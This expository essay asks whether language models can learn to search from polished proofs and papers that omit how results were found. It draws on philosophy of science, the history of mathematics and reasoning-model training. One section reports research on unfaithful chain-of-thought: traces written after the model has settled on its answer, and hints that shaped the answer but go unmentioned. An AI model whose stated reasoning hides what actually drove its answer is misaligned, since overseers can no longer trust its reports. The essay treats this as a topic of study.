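# What language models learn about reasoning from text that justifies results but does not record their discovery

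## Finding a result and writing it up

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write from a very large body of existing text. Much of the careful reasoning in that text is finished work, such as textbook proofs, journal papers and worked solutions to exam problems. Finished work gives an argument for a result but usually omits the earlier attempts. Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn to find results from such arguments. They also disagree about whether the reasoning that current models write out before they answer describes how the model reached its answer or only justifies an answer the model already had. A short proof from a first course in analysis illustrates both disputes.

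### Where the 7 comes from

The statement to prove is that x² tends to 9 as x tends to 3. In exact terms: for every tolerance ε > 0, however small, there is a distance δ > 0 such that x² lies within ε of 9 whenever x lies within δ of 3 (the point x = 3 itself doesn't count). A textbook proof goes roughly like this:

> Let ε > 0 and let δ = min(1, ε/7). Suppose 0 < |x − 3| < δ. Then |x − 3| < 1, so x lies between 2 and 4, and |x + 3| < 7. Therefore |x² − 9| = |x − 3||x + 3| < (ε/7) · 7 = ε.

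If ε = 0.07, then ε/7 is 0.01, which is smaller than 1, so δ = 0.01. At x = 3.01 the square is 9.0601, which differs from 9 by 0.0601 and is within the tolerance. This test is slightly stricter than the proof requires, because the definition only covers points closer to 3 than δ, and 3.01 is exactly δ away. The largest δ that works for this ε is √9.07 − 3, or about 0.0116. The recipe gives a slightly smaller value, which is fine because the definition only requires that some δ work.

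The proof is complete, but a reader can check every line and still not know how anyone thought of 7 or 1. In the Physics Forums thread *Help Understanding this simple proof?*, nickadams, a self-described beginner at proofs, asked why the proof in this same example assumes that x is within 1 of 3, rather than within 0.1, 0.5 or 0.001. Another user replied that those would have worked too, and that the textbook probably chose 1 because it is easy to work with. That is correct. Starting from 0.5 gives δ = min(0.5, ε/6.5), and the proof still works.

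The scratch work starts at the other end, with the goal of making |x² − 9| smaller than ε. Factoring turns it into |x − 3||x + 3|. The choice of δ directly controls the first factor but not the second. Dividing by the second factor and setting δ = ε/|x + 3| fails, because one δ has to work for every nearby x, and this one changes with x. The mistake is common enough that Malagoda Gamage (2026), in *Scaffold-Write-Debug*, gave analysis students a proof containing it (for x² tending to 4) and asked them to find and repair the fault.

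The argument requires a fixed upper bound on |x + 3|. No bound holds for all x, but only values of x near 3 matter. If x is within 1 of 3, then x + 3 is between 5 and 7, so the product |x + 3||x − 3| is at most 7|x − 3|. This is less than ε when |x − 3| is less than ε/7. So δ must be at most 1 and at most ε/7, which is why the first line of the proof sets δ to the smaller of the two.

Lecturers teach this two-step routine explicitly. UC Riverside's *Formal Definition* tells students to build the proof backwards in scratch work and then reverse the steps. Notes from Millersville University use the same method for 5x + 4, working backwards on "scratch paper" and then writing the proof forwards. In *ε−δ Continuity*, Maguire (2023) spends more than a page finding a δ that works for x² at the point 1, and only then writes out the clean proof with δ = min(1, ε/3). The 3 is there because x + 1 stays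 below 3 when x is within 1 of that point.

The reversal is necessary because scratch work begins by assuming what needs to be proved, so an argument in that order would be circular. But it can also hide from the reader how the proof was found. In *The Subterfuge of Epsilon and Delta*, a Scientific American columnist describes thinking that starts from delta and writing that starts from epsilon, and remarks that authors can almost seem to be covering their tracks.

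### Discovery, justification, search

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery from the context of justification, terms that Hans Reichenbach introduced in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). The context of discovery is the process by which someone arrives at an idea or result, here the fumbling that ended in ε/7. The context of justification is the argument or evidence that shows the result to be acceptable, here the four-line proof. The two deserve separate names because the proof would be just as good if its author had copied the 7 from someone else.

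Discovery and justification need not be separate in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* notes that people who distinguish them don't usually assume that someone fully develops a theory before testing it. The limit proof is a small example, because noticing that ε/|x + 3| is illegitimate is a check made in the middle of the discovery.

Search is trying, rejecting and revising approaches until one works. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes it more formally as a chain of states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, in which an operation turns each state into the next until the current state passes a test. On this account, a procedure is a search because the choice of the next operation and the moment of stopping both depend on what has turned up so far, not because it has many steps. The scratch work fits this description, since the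 failure of one candidate for δ is the reason for the next move. The printed proof also has several steps, but they are all fixed in advance.

A rational reconstruction is an account of reasoning rewritten in logical order rather than the order in which it happened. Textbook proofs are obvious examples, and the scratch work above is a less obvious one. It contains a single instructive mistake, corrected at once, whereas a real student may have plugged in numbers for ten minutes and dropped a sign. Scratch work printed in books calls for the same caution. The textbook *Arbitrarily Close for Summer 2022 Analysis* (2022) includes rough work throughout, and says that it sometimes explores "things I know will *not* work out". This is rare and generous to students, but a dead end that the author knew about beforehand demonstrates searching and only loosely records it.

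### How a language model gets its reasoning

Training happens in stages, and Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) set out the usual sequence in *Thinking Machines*. It begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large corpus. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the one that came next. This stage teaches a model to simulate the patterns of reasoning in human texts, but Asperti and colleagues stress that nobody designed it to teach reasoning.

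The limit proof shows why the order of the text matters. Suppose the model has read as far as "let δ = min(1," and must predict what follows. The 7 comes from the bound on |x + 3|, which the proof doesn't state until two sentences later. To predict the 7, the model must either have already worked out the bound internally or have seen this proof or a similar one before. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a far harder example, an olympiad problem about a rotating line whose short solution makes sense only to someone who already knows where it leads.

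After pretraining, developers usually train the model on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a prompt with a desired response, and the model learns to predict every token of the response. The model is still predicting existing text, but from a smaller and better selected set. If the desired responses are polished solutions, the model gets more practice at predicting them.

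Outcome-based reinforcement learning works differently. It rewards a model when its final answer checks out, whatever reasoning led there. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a detailed public account of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A program checks each final answer, by comparing it with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests, and a second reward goes to attempts that follow the required layout. The training procedure then scores every attempt against its own group:

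advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the layout and 4 get the answer right. Counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The score applies to the whole attempt, so if a correct attempt includes two dead ends, training reinforces those too.

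This scheme does not reward the reasoning itself. When the task is to find the limit of x² as x tends to 3, a model that substitutes 3 and reports 9 gets the same reward as one that works through an ε-δ proof. Rewarding the proof requires a different checker, such as the proof assistant that Asperti and colleagues list. A proof assistant is a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language.

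Real training is more complicated than this outline. It may also include a stage in which a separate model is trained to imitate human preferences and then used to assign rewards. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, without an intermediate stage of training on examples of good answers. For R1, the company restored that stage, using several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning, partly because R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

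### Traces and faithfulness

Language models trained to write long reasoning before they answer are called reasoning models. The reasoning text is called the trace, or chain of thought, and the final answer comes after it. DeepSeek's template puts the reasoning and the answer in separate pairs of tags, so a program can check the answer without looking at the trace.

The trace helps the model as well as the reader. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, which may not be enough for a problem that needs many dependent steps. If the model writes down intermediate results, it can read them back and continue from them. Xiang and colleagues give an example. The expression (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x equals 1 whenever it is defined, so its value at x = π is 1. Strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude, never got it right when asked for that value directly.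 A model told to go step by step could factor, cancel and arrive at 1.

A trace may still be an inaccurate account of where an answer came from. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this in terms of the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer through the trace (P → C → A). In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer without going through the trace (P → A), even if the trace looks plausible.

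Faithfulness and correctness are easy to confuse. Suppose a model immediately recalls that the limit is 9 and then writes out the ε–δ argument above. Every line of the trace is valid, but the trace is unfaithful because the model would have answered 9 without it. Now suppose another model makes an error in its trace and answers 8 as a result. That trace is faithful but wrong. The first trace is more useful for checking whether 9 is right, and the second for learning how the model works.

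### Three questions and four views

Arguments about models and reasoning often slide between three questions:

- What does the text record?
- What does a model learn from the text?
- What does the model's own trace record?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. If every textbook printed honest scratch work, a model might still learn only its style, writing "that fails, try something else" at plausible intervals without being able to tell when something has failed. People can have similar trouble. In *Please, do tell* (2025), a teacher describes dividing the board into a private space and a public space to show a class how rough work becomes a convergence proof. That went well, but when the students were later asked for divergence proofs, which the teacher had not modelled, many handed in muddled work. This is one classroom anecdote, but it shows that people can have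 access to a record of searching without becoming skilled at it. A model could also have the skill without the record, if it learned the skill from another source.

A model that is good at searching may still write an uninformative trace, because it could do much of its search in internal computation and write down only the part that succeeded. A trace can also be faithful without containing any search, as when a model adds two long numbers digit by digit and actually uses each digit. Experimental results on faithfulness are mixed so far. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which models often took their answer from a hint in the prompt and left the hint out of the trace. It also cites work that found traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to get the answer.

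Researchers have proposed four views on these questions. Xiang and colleagues hold that models lack a record of search because textbooks contain advanced proofs without the thinking that produced them, and that models therefore need training on the search itself to solve hard problems. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat finished text as the compressed result of a longer thought process, and argue that a model can infer the missing thoughts and learn from them. DeepSeek holds that models learn to search from trial and reward, without human demonstrations. The fourth view is that models' reasoning traces are themselves justifications, and may be post-hoc rationalization, meaning reasons the model composed after it had settled on an answer.

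That last view has some support from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which examined nine openly available models and found that a trace often continues after the model has in effect committed to its answer. It also fits a more general observation in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), that models develop their own strategies during training and that their developers cannot readily tell what those strategies are.

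Xiang, Ruan and DeepSeek give different accounts of where a model's ability to search could come from, so their views compete at least in part. The view about traces is compatible with all three. Someone could accept everything DeepSeek reports about learning from reward and still doubt that a given trace shows how the model got to 9.

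## What papers and proofs leave out

Xiang et al. and Ruan et al. both assume that finished text omits the thinking behind it. The ε–δ proof fits this assumption, but it is a single textbook exercise, and the assumption is meant to cover most careful writing in science and mathematics. People in those fields were debating it long before anyone trained a language model. Their evidence is mostly testimony and case histories, plus a few surveys and counts from the last fifteen years.

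### Reichenbach and Popper

Reichenbach separated discovery from justification to decide what philosophers of knowledge should study. He described real thinking as vague and fluctuating, and said it may skip whole groups of steps that a complete exposition would need. A theory of knowledge therefore can't both be logically complete and match how people think. Reichenbach left the study of actual thinking to psychologists and wanted philosophers to study a "logical substitute", a chain of justifiable steps from the same starting point to the same result. He called this rational reconstruction, a term he borrowed from Rudolf Carnap.

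In 1938, Hans Reichenbach explained that a rational reconstruction corresponds to the form in which people communicate their thinking, rather than the form in which they do it. One of his examples was a mathematician publishing a new demonstration, which he wrote would "almost" match a rational reconstruction. He used the difference between a published proof and the thinking that led to it as an illustration, and expected readers to accept it without evidence.

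He didn't regard the gap as a defect. He held that a reconstruction is in some ways better than the original thinking, and that people often feel they understand their own thoughts only once they see them laid out. The reconstruction isn't free invention either, because a "postulate of correspondence" ties it to what the thinker actually thought. How closely the two correspond affects how much of the original thinking anyone can recover from the text.

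Karl Popper took a harder line in *The Problem of Induction* (1959), writing that the act of conceiving a theory seemed to him "neither to call for logical analysis nor to be susceptible of it". He left the question of how someone comes up with a new idea, whether a theory or a tune, to empirical psychology. If there were nothing more to say about discovery, papers would leave out little beyond the fact that someone had an idea.

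But Popper conceded that scientists judge, alter and reject their own inspirations, and that a logical analysis of this testing could count as a kind of rational reconstruction, though only a skeleton of what happened. Search consists largely of such judging, altering and rejecting. Perhaps nobody can say why factoring x² − 9 came to mind, but the reason for giving up on δ = ε/|x + 3| can be stated in one sentence. Much of what the printed proof omits therefore belongs to what Popper himself counted as logic, and an author could include it.

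### Medawar's charge

In the BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar (1964) called the standard scientific paper a fraud because it gives "a totally misleading narrative" of the thinking that led to the discovery. This is a more serious charge than omission, though he did not mean that scientists faked their facts.

Medawar was criticizing the usual layout of a biology paper. An introduction names the field, a survey of previous work follows, and then come the methods. In the results section the authors present facts and carefully avoid interpreting them until the discussion. Medawar thought this layout rested on a false theory that scientists first observe without prejudice and then generalize. In his view every experiment starts from an expectation, which determines which observations count as relevant and which methods are worth using.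 Authors who hold back their hypothesis until the end present their work as if they had followed a method that nobody uses.

Medawar admitted to exaggerating, and his talk is one well-placed scientist's account, with no comparison of any particular paper with the work behind it. His remedy is milder than his accusation. He wanted scientists to move the discussion to the front and stop being ashamed that they arrive at hypotheses by guesswork. A paper rearranged this way would open with the hypothesis that survived but still omit any that failed.

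Medawar also exempted mathematics from his criticism. He said that when someone deduces a theorem from Euclid's axioms, discovery and proof can be the same process. The 7 in the limit proof is a small counterexample, since it was discovered by working in the opposite direction from the deduction.

### Euler's formula

The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave a much larger counterexample in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), set in an invented classroom where a teacher and some argumentative pupils work through the history of one formula. Lakatos had translated George Pólya's work on mathematical problem solving into Hungarian, and he wanted to continue where Pólya stopped.

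The formula concerns polyhedra, solids with flat faces such as cubes and pyramids. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that V − E + F equals 2 for one polyhedron after another. The teacher offers a proof based on an idea of Augustin-Louis Cauchy's from 1811:

1. Imagine that the surface is thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The cube now has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 5 faces, so the sum is 1, and it is enough to show that the sum is 1 for every such flat network.
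2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the sum stays the same. The cube needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. The sum stays the same again, and the last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The proof looks sound, and Lakatos quotes a nineteenth-century mathematician who thought it had put the matter beyond doubt. But one of the pupils removes a triangle from the middle of the network, which takes away a face but no edge. The teacher repairs the third step by allowing only triangles on the boundary to be removed. The pupil then finds an order for the cube's ten triangles in which the eighth removal takes away two edges and no vertex. That changes the sum and leaves two triangles disconnected. The teacher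 then claims only that some suitable order exists, but cannot say how to find it.

These objections damage the proof and leave the formula alone. Other examples break the formula:

| Object | V | E | F | V − E + F | How the formula's defender redefines "polyhedron" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | It is a surface, so this object is two polyhedra |
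| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 | Exactly two polygons meet at every edge |
| Two tetrahedra joined at a vertex | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 | A route links the inside of any polygon to the inside of any other without passing through a vertex |

Lakatos called this defence monster-barring. According to his footnotes, Simon Lhuilier thought of the nested cubes around 1812 after seeing an opaque crystal inside a translucent one in a friend's mineral collection. Johann Hessel rediscovered them twenty years later, also from crystals, and added the joined tetrahedra.

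In the extracts from *Proofs and Refutations* (1964), later pupils do better than redefining "polyhedron" to exclude counterexamples. One proposal limits the theorem to convex polyhedra, which is safe but has nothing to do with how the proof works. A better proposal writes the assumptions the proof needs into the theorem, which then covers "simple" polyhedra (those that can be stretched flat once a face is removed) whose faces have no holes.

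A textbook in what Lakatos called the deductivist style gives the final definition, theorem and proof. According to Lakatos, the definition that excludes the joined tetrahedra first appeared in an 1865 work by August Möbius, and some modern textbooks reproduce it without mentioning the objects it was meant to exclude. Its clauses look as arbitrary as the 1 in min(1, ε/7). Paul Wolfson, in *Philosophy Enters the Mathematics Classroom*, reports a similar complaint about Walter Rudin's *Principles of Mathematical Analysis*, which Lakatos considered one of the best books of its type. Rudin defines functions of bounded variation, but a student who asks why they matter has to wait for a later theorem, which connects them to a kind of integral that Rudin introduced with just as little explanation.

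The Mathematical Association of America notes that some critics think polyhedra are an unfair example to generalize from, because people can picture the counterexamples. Lakatos had a second case, uniform convergence in analysis, but Wolfson cites a reviewer who found the history much less convincing there, partly because Lakatos had separated the problem from the other questions that analysts of the time were working on. Lakatos also admitted that his classroom dialogue, though it criticizes tidied-up mathematics, was itself a "rationally reconstructed" history, with the real history in the footnotes.

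His claim about the definition still holds despite all this, because it depends only on the dates, and Hessel's tetrahedra came 33 years before Möbius's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) summarizes the broader view, which is that watertight deductions are the possibly temporary end-points of a long debate. Supporting that view would take many more cases.

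### What other mathematicians miss in a proof

Working mathematicians have made related complaints. Reuben Hersh, whom Wolfson quotes, described a dominant style in journals in which writers are strict about definitions and proofs but explain almost nothing about why a problem is interesting or why they chose a particular method. In a later essay, *Mathematics Has a Front and a Back* (1991), Hersh borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between a restaurant's dining room and its kitchen. The front is the finished mathematics in journals and textbooks, and the back is what mathematicians tell each other in offices and corridors, which is tentative, fragmentary and full of guesses. Hersh thought that people who see only the front come to believe that mathematics is more certain and unified than it is.

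The geometer and Fields medallist William Thurston described a different omission in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). His early work was on foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He proved strong theorems and published them in the conventional style, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the field. He thought they left partly because his papers gave them results without the way of thinking that had produced them, and partly because of a rumour that he was about to solve everything. When he moved on to three-dimensional geometry, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought about it, and the field grew. This is Thurston's own account of one career, and it can't separate these causes.

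Lakatos objected that finished proofs leave out the counterexamples, and Thurston that they leave out the mental pictures. A log of every failed attempt would supply what Lakatos wanted but might not supply what Thurston wanted, because it can list the steps someone took without conveying how they saw the problem. Claims about what finished text lacks often fail to distinguish these two omissions.

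Machine-checked proofs are an extreme case. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) discusses the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude announced on November 20, 2026. It came with about seventeen million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, and two Lean organizations certified it the next day. Mathematicians could then publicly state their grounds for accepting the theorem, but explaining why the argument works and which of its ideas matter was a separate task.

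### Krebs's notebooks

Scientists can misremember how they worked, but historians can check their accounts where laboratory notebooks survive. Frederic L. Holmes did this for the biochemist Hans Krebs in *Hans Krebs* (1991), using the notebooks and long interviews with Krebs. Part of the book covers the discovery of how the liver makes urea.

The finished result is a cycle of three reactions. Ornithine, an amino acid, takes up ammonia and carbon dioxide and becomes citrulline. Citrulline takes up more ammonia and becomes arginine. Arginine splits into urea and ornithine, and the ornithine starts the cycle again.

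In July 1931 Krebs and a medical student, Kurt Henseleit, began adding one substance after another to slices of rat liver and measuring how much urea the slices produced. In mid-November they added ornithine together with ammonia, and urea production jumped. They were not yet looking for a cycle. They tried related compounds, which did not have the effect, and smaller amounts of ornithine. One molecule of ornithine turned out to support the production of many molecules of urea, so it had to be acting as a catalyst and not as raw material. The cyclic explanation came in the spring of 1932.

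In the notebooks, ornithine is one entry in a long series of trials, though the ring makes it look like the natural place to begin. Someone who had only the three reactions could reconstruct a sensible route to them, but would have no particular reason to include months of testing other things. Even a notebook page may record what Krebs added and how much urea he got but not why he chose that substance, which is one reason Holmes needed the interviews.

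### Programs that rediscover

Herbert Simon and his colleagues took Popper's remark about new ideas as a challenge. If having an idea is a kind of problem solving, a computer should be able to do some of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on discovery, their programs searched from state to state for one that met the goal, using rules of thumb to pick promising states so that they didn't have to try every one.

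The program BACON searched tables of numbers for laws. If a quantity was constant, it reported a law. If two quantities rose together, it computed their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it computed their product. Suppose three planets are at distances D of 1, 4 and 9 from the sun and orbit it in times P of 1, 8 and 27. D and P rise together, so the program computes D/P and gets 1, 1/2 and 1/3. This falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P, which is 1, 2 and 3. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is 1 for all three planets. The program reports this constant as a law, and it is Kepler's third law.

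BACON's steps are short enough to print, and they include two quantities that were not the answer. So explicit rules can make at least some discoveries, which one would not expect from Popper's talk of an irrational element. But a person chose the two columns of numbers that BACON started from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such programs could not decide which data were relevant or what form of law to look for, decisions that Kepler also had to make.

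KEKADA, which Deepak Kulkarni and Simon described in 1988, stayed closer to a historical record because they built it from Holmes's reconstruction of the urea work. (The Stanford entry gives its subject as the Krebs cycle, a later and more famous discovery by Krebs.) The program predicts the results of experiments and investigates when a result is far from its prediction. When ornithine and ammonia yield far more urea than expected, it checks whether similar substances do the same and then looks for a mechanism. The designers could hardly have found the rule about surprises without the record of the search, because nothing in the ring of three reactions is surprising.

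### Predictions made afterwards

Krebs and Kepler are unusual people to generalize from. Surveys cover more ordinary research, but only one kind of tidying, in which a researcher finds something unexpected and writes the paper as if they had predicted it. Psychologists have called this HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) since 1998.

In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked about 2,000 psychologists whether they had ever reported an unexpected finding as one they had predicted from the start. In the ordinary version of the survey, 27% said yes. In another version, the researchers told respondents that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, and 35% said yes. Hannah Fraser and colleagues put a similar question to ecologists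 and evolutionary biologists in *Questionable Research Practices in Ecology and Evolution* (2018), and 51% said yes. Both surveys counted someone who had done it once the same as someone who did it regularly, so the figures are weak evidence of what share of papers contain an invented prediction.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, compared ordinary psychology articles with registered reports, a format in which the journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis found support in 96% of the 152 ordinary articles and 44% of the 71 registered reports.

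Rewriting alone does not explain the gap of 52 percentage points. Some failed studies never become papers, and some authors report only the analysis that worked. Many of the registered reports were attempts to replicate earlier findings, possibly ones that people already doubted. Still, a reader who learned about psychology from ordinary articles would think that researchers' hunches are nearly always right.

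These numbers also weaken the case for Medawar's remedy. He complained that scientists concealed their hypotheses and pretended to begin with facts. Psychologists now state the hypothesis first, roughly as he wanted, but a fair number have at some point made it up after seeing the data. Researchers can fit their account to whatever order of presentation is required.

### Is discovery really so separate?

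The premise would be weaker if discovery and justification were not very different. Norwood Russell Hanson argued in the late 1950s that proposing a hypothesis has a logic of its own. In his scheme, an investigator finds something surprising, sees that it would not be surprising if a certain type of hypothesis were true, and so has good reason to work on hypotheses of that type. The urea work fits this scheme well enough, since it is surprising that a small amount of ornithine yields a lot of urea, but it would not be if something in the liver regenerated the ornithine.

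The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the standard objections to Hanson's scheme. Many different hypotheses can explain the same surprising observation, so the scheme is too permissive. It also assumes that the investigator already has a type of hypothesis in mind, without explaining where that came from. Hanson argued that discovery was reasonable, and his main historical example was Kepler's discovery that Mars moves in an ellipse. Scholars now widely agree that his account doesn't match what Kepler did, so it is another rational reconstruction of discovery.

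His general position has held up better than his example. Thomas Nickles (1998) reports in *Discovery, logic of* that by the 1980s and 1990s philosophers were again treating discovery as a proper subject, and he defends a flexible version of the idea. These philosophers think some ways of looking for new ideas are better than others, though few expect a recipe that guarantees them.

Lakatos attacked the distinction between discovery and justification. He thought that how people arrive at a conjecture affects how they prove it, and that ideas for a proof change what they are trying to prove (Martin and Pease, 2013, *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*). For example, in the case of the polyhedra, Cauchy's attempted proof supplied the conditions that ended up in the theorem.

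Writing can be part of discovery too. Holmes argued in *Scientific Writing and Scientific Discovery* (1987) that the chemist Antoine Lavoisier worked out some of his ideas while drafting and redrafting his papers. Hadari and Koberda make the same point about mathematicians, who discover things and change their definitions as they write.

This overlap means that a finished argument keeps more of the search than Medawar's word "fraud" suggests. The factoring of x² − 9 and the bound of 7 appear in both the scratch work and the printed proof, though the bound appears in a different place. The proof omits the failed candidate for δ, the reason it failed, and the order in which the rest was found. A reader can therefore learn many useful moves from print, but much less about when to give up on one.

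### Writing that does show the search

Some people publish the work that leads to a proof. In early 2009 Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help find a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics, which became the first Polymath project. In *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* (2009), Gowers and Michael Nielsen counted about 800 substantive comments by 27 people over 37 days, totaling roughly 170,000 words. The comments contain guesses, corrections and ideas that failed. The resulting journal paper is a small fraction of that length.

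Question-and-answer sites such as MathOverflow contain some of the same material, though a good answer there is often as polished as a textbook. Letters can record an idea before anyone has proved it. Hadari and Koberda give the example of Robert Langlands's seventeen-page handwritten letter to André Weil, which started a research programme that continues today. Software developers keep histories of every saved change to their code, including changes they later undid. All of these records are incomplete. A developer can merge twenty changes, mistakes included, into one clean change before sharing them. Even in the Polymath threads, people did some of their thinking before they typed, and they knew that others were reading.

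Ordinary journals also record search in a way that is easy to miss, because no single paper contains it. Hadari and Koberda list six kinds of unsuccessful inquiry:

- a counterexample or argument refutes a conjecture
- a proposed definition turns out to be inconsistent
- an attempted proof or construction fails
- the existing concepts are inadequate for the problem
- a line of research leads nowhere for a long time
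- the attempt remains unresolved

Mathematicians do publish refutations. Lhuilier's nested cubes appeared in a journal about a year after Cauchy's proof, and Lakatos could reconstruct the history of Euler's formula largely because its successive stages were in print. A model trained on all of those papers would have the same material, but it would be spread over more than a century and several languages, with little to show that it belonged to one continuous search. Failed attempts at a proof are much less likely to be published, except when the author misses the error and someone else finds it after publication.

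The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Human text does contain records of search, but it rarely contains one person's search from start to finish, wrong turns included, next to the polished result. Finished papers and proofs usually omit their authors' private failures and the reasons for abandoning those attempts, and they often misstate the order of events. They do keep the steps that worked, and a series of papers on one problem can show how a field's views changed. Fuller records of search exist on public websites of the kind that developers use for pretraining.

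## The view that models lack a record of search

People sometimes publish the search that led to a solution, but a model in pretraining reads far more finished solutions. Xiang and colleagues argue that this imbalance matters most for hard problems. Even the first line of a solution to a hard problem depends on thinking that isn't written down.

### Why the first step can be the hardest

Checking the line "8051 = 83 × 97" takes one multiplication, but someone writing it from left to right has to find 83 before writing anything after the equals sign. One way is to notice that 8051 is 49 less than 8100, which makes it 90² − 7², or (90 − 7)(90 + 7). None of this appears in the printed line. The length of a solution therefore doesn't limit how much work it took to find. With textbook methods, the work of finding factors grows very quickly as the numbers get longer, while the printed line gains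 only a few digits.

Xiang and colleagues put this in general terms. Call the question q, the written steps s₁ to sₙ and the answer a. A worked solution reads as if its author went from q to s₁, then to s₂, and so on to a. For hard problems, they think the real order is

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

The z's are latent thoughts, the unwritten thinking behind the text. In the factoring example, they are the 8100, the 49 and the difference of two squares. The brackets mean that the steps and the answer are produced together once the thinking is done.

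The trouble for a model follows from a basic rule of probability. To give the first written step its correct probability, the model has to add up all the trains of thought that could have led to it:

p(s₁ | q) = Σ p(s₁ | z, q) × p(z | q), summed over every possible sequence z = z₁, …, z_K

If the text included the thoughts, the model could predict them one at a time, and each prediction might be fairly easy. Since it doesn't, the model has to do the equivalent of the whole sum internally before it writes s₁, with a limited amount of computation. Xiang and colleagues conclude that predicting the steps can have "arbitrarily high complexity". Researchers use the same argument to explain why models do better when they write out steps before answering. Here it implies that writing out the thoughts would help models produce the steps.

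The argument's proponents say it does not apply to simple algebra, counting and basic geometry, where the steps in a textbook are the ones people use to find the solution. Someone who follows the procedure gets the answer, and each step is small enough for a model to learn. The proponents use this to explain why GPT-4o and Claude could solve most of the easier problems in MATH, a set of school competition problems, but struggled with the harder ones. They admit that the boundary between the two kinds of problem is blurred, because a model can do part of the unwritten thinking internally.

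As part of their evidence, Xiang and colleagues compared the lengths of solutions to competition problems. OpenAI's o1 models, an early family of reasoning models, wrote about as much as people do on the easiest problems and far more on the hard ones, while most earlier models wrote solutions of roughly human length. Xiang and colleagues interpret the extra text as the thinking that written solutions leave out. This is plausible, but length is weak evidence for it, because they also found that advanced reasoning models repeat essentially the same steps many times.

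They also trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on worked solutions and tested it on 500 MATH problems. Training raised the accuracy of its first-choice answers from about 20% to about 40%. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the final version solved almost 85% of them at least once. So a model that has only imitated solutions can often produce a correct answer that isn't its first choice. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky, because the test checked only the final result.

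The theory also has a gap, because the sum above describes what a perfect predictor would have to compute, and a real model need not be perfect. It can memorize a famous solution, or give the right first step a small probability alongside other plausible ways to begin.

### The windmill problem

Xiang and colleagues illustrate their argument with Problem 2 of the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem concerns a finite set of at least two points in the plane, with no three on one line. A line through one of the points, called the pivot, turns clockwise about it until it hits another point. That point becomes the new pivot, and the line keeps turning clockwise in this way forever. The task is to show that, for any such set, some starting point and starting line make every point a pivot infinitely often.

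Whether the line reaches every point in the set depends on how it starts. Suppose the set consists of the three corners of an equilateral triangle and its centre. A line that starts at a corner, just touching the triangle, moves from corner to corner forever and never reaches the centre. A line that starts at the centre keeps coming back to it and also reaches all three corners.

The official solution, in the IMO 2011 problem selection committee's *IMO 2011 shortlist*, starts with a line that divides the other points equally. For an odd number of points, 2n + 1, it goes like this:

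1. Pick any point P and a line through it with n points on each side. There always is one. As a line makes half a turn about P, the counts on its two sides swap, and they change by one at a time, so at some moment they are equal.
2. Give the line a direction, so that it has a left and a right. When the pivot changes from T to U, T ends up on the side where U was. The number of points on each side therefore stays the same.
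3. After half a turn, the line is parallel to its starting position and still has n points on each side. Only one line in that direction can do this, because sliding it sideways to another point would upset the balance. So the line is back where it started, with left and right exchanged.
4. Every point except P has now changed sides. A point can only change sides if the line hits it, which makes it a pivot. The same happens in every later half turn.

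With an even number of points, one side has an extra point and the committee's argument uses a full turn.

The problem does not mention counting points or dividing them in half. Step 1 is easy to carry out, but a writer has no obvious reason to start there before finding that steps 2 and 3 work. Xiang and colleagues print a shorter version that leaves out step 2, so it lacks part of the justification as well as any record of the discovery.

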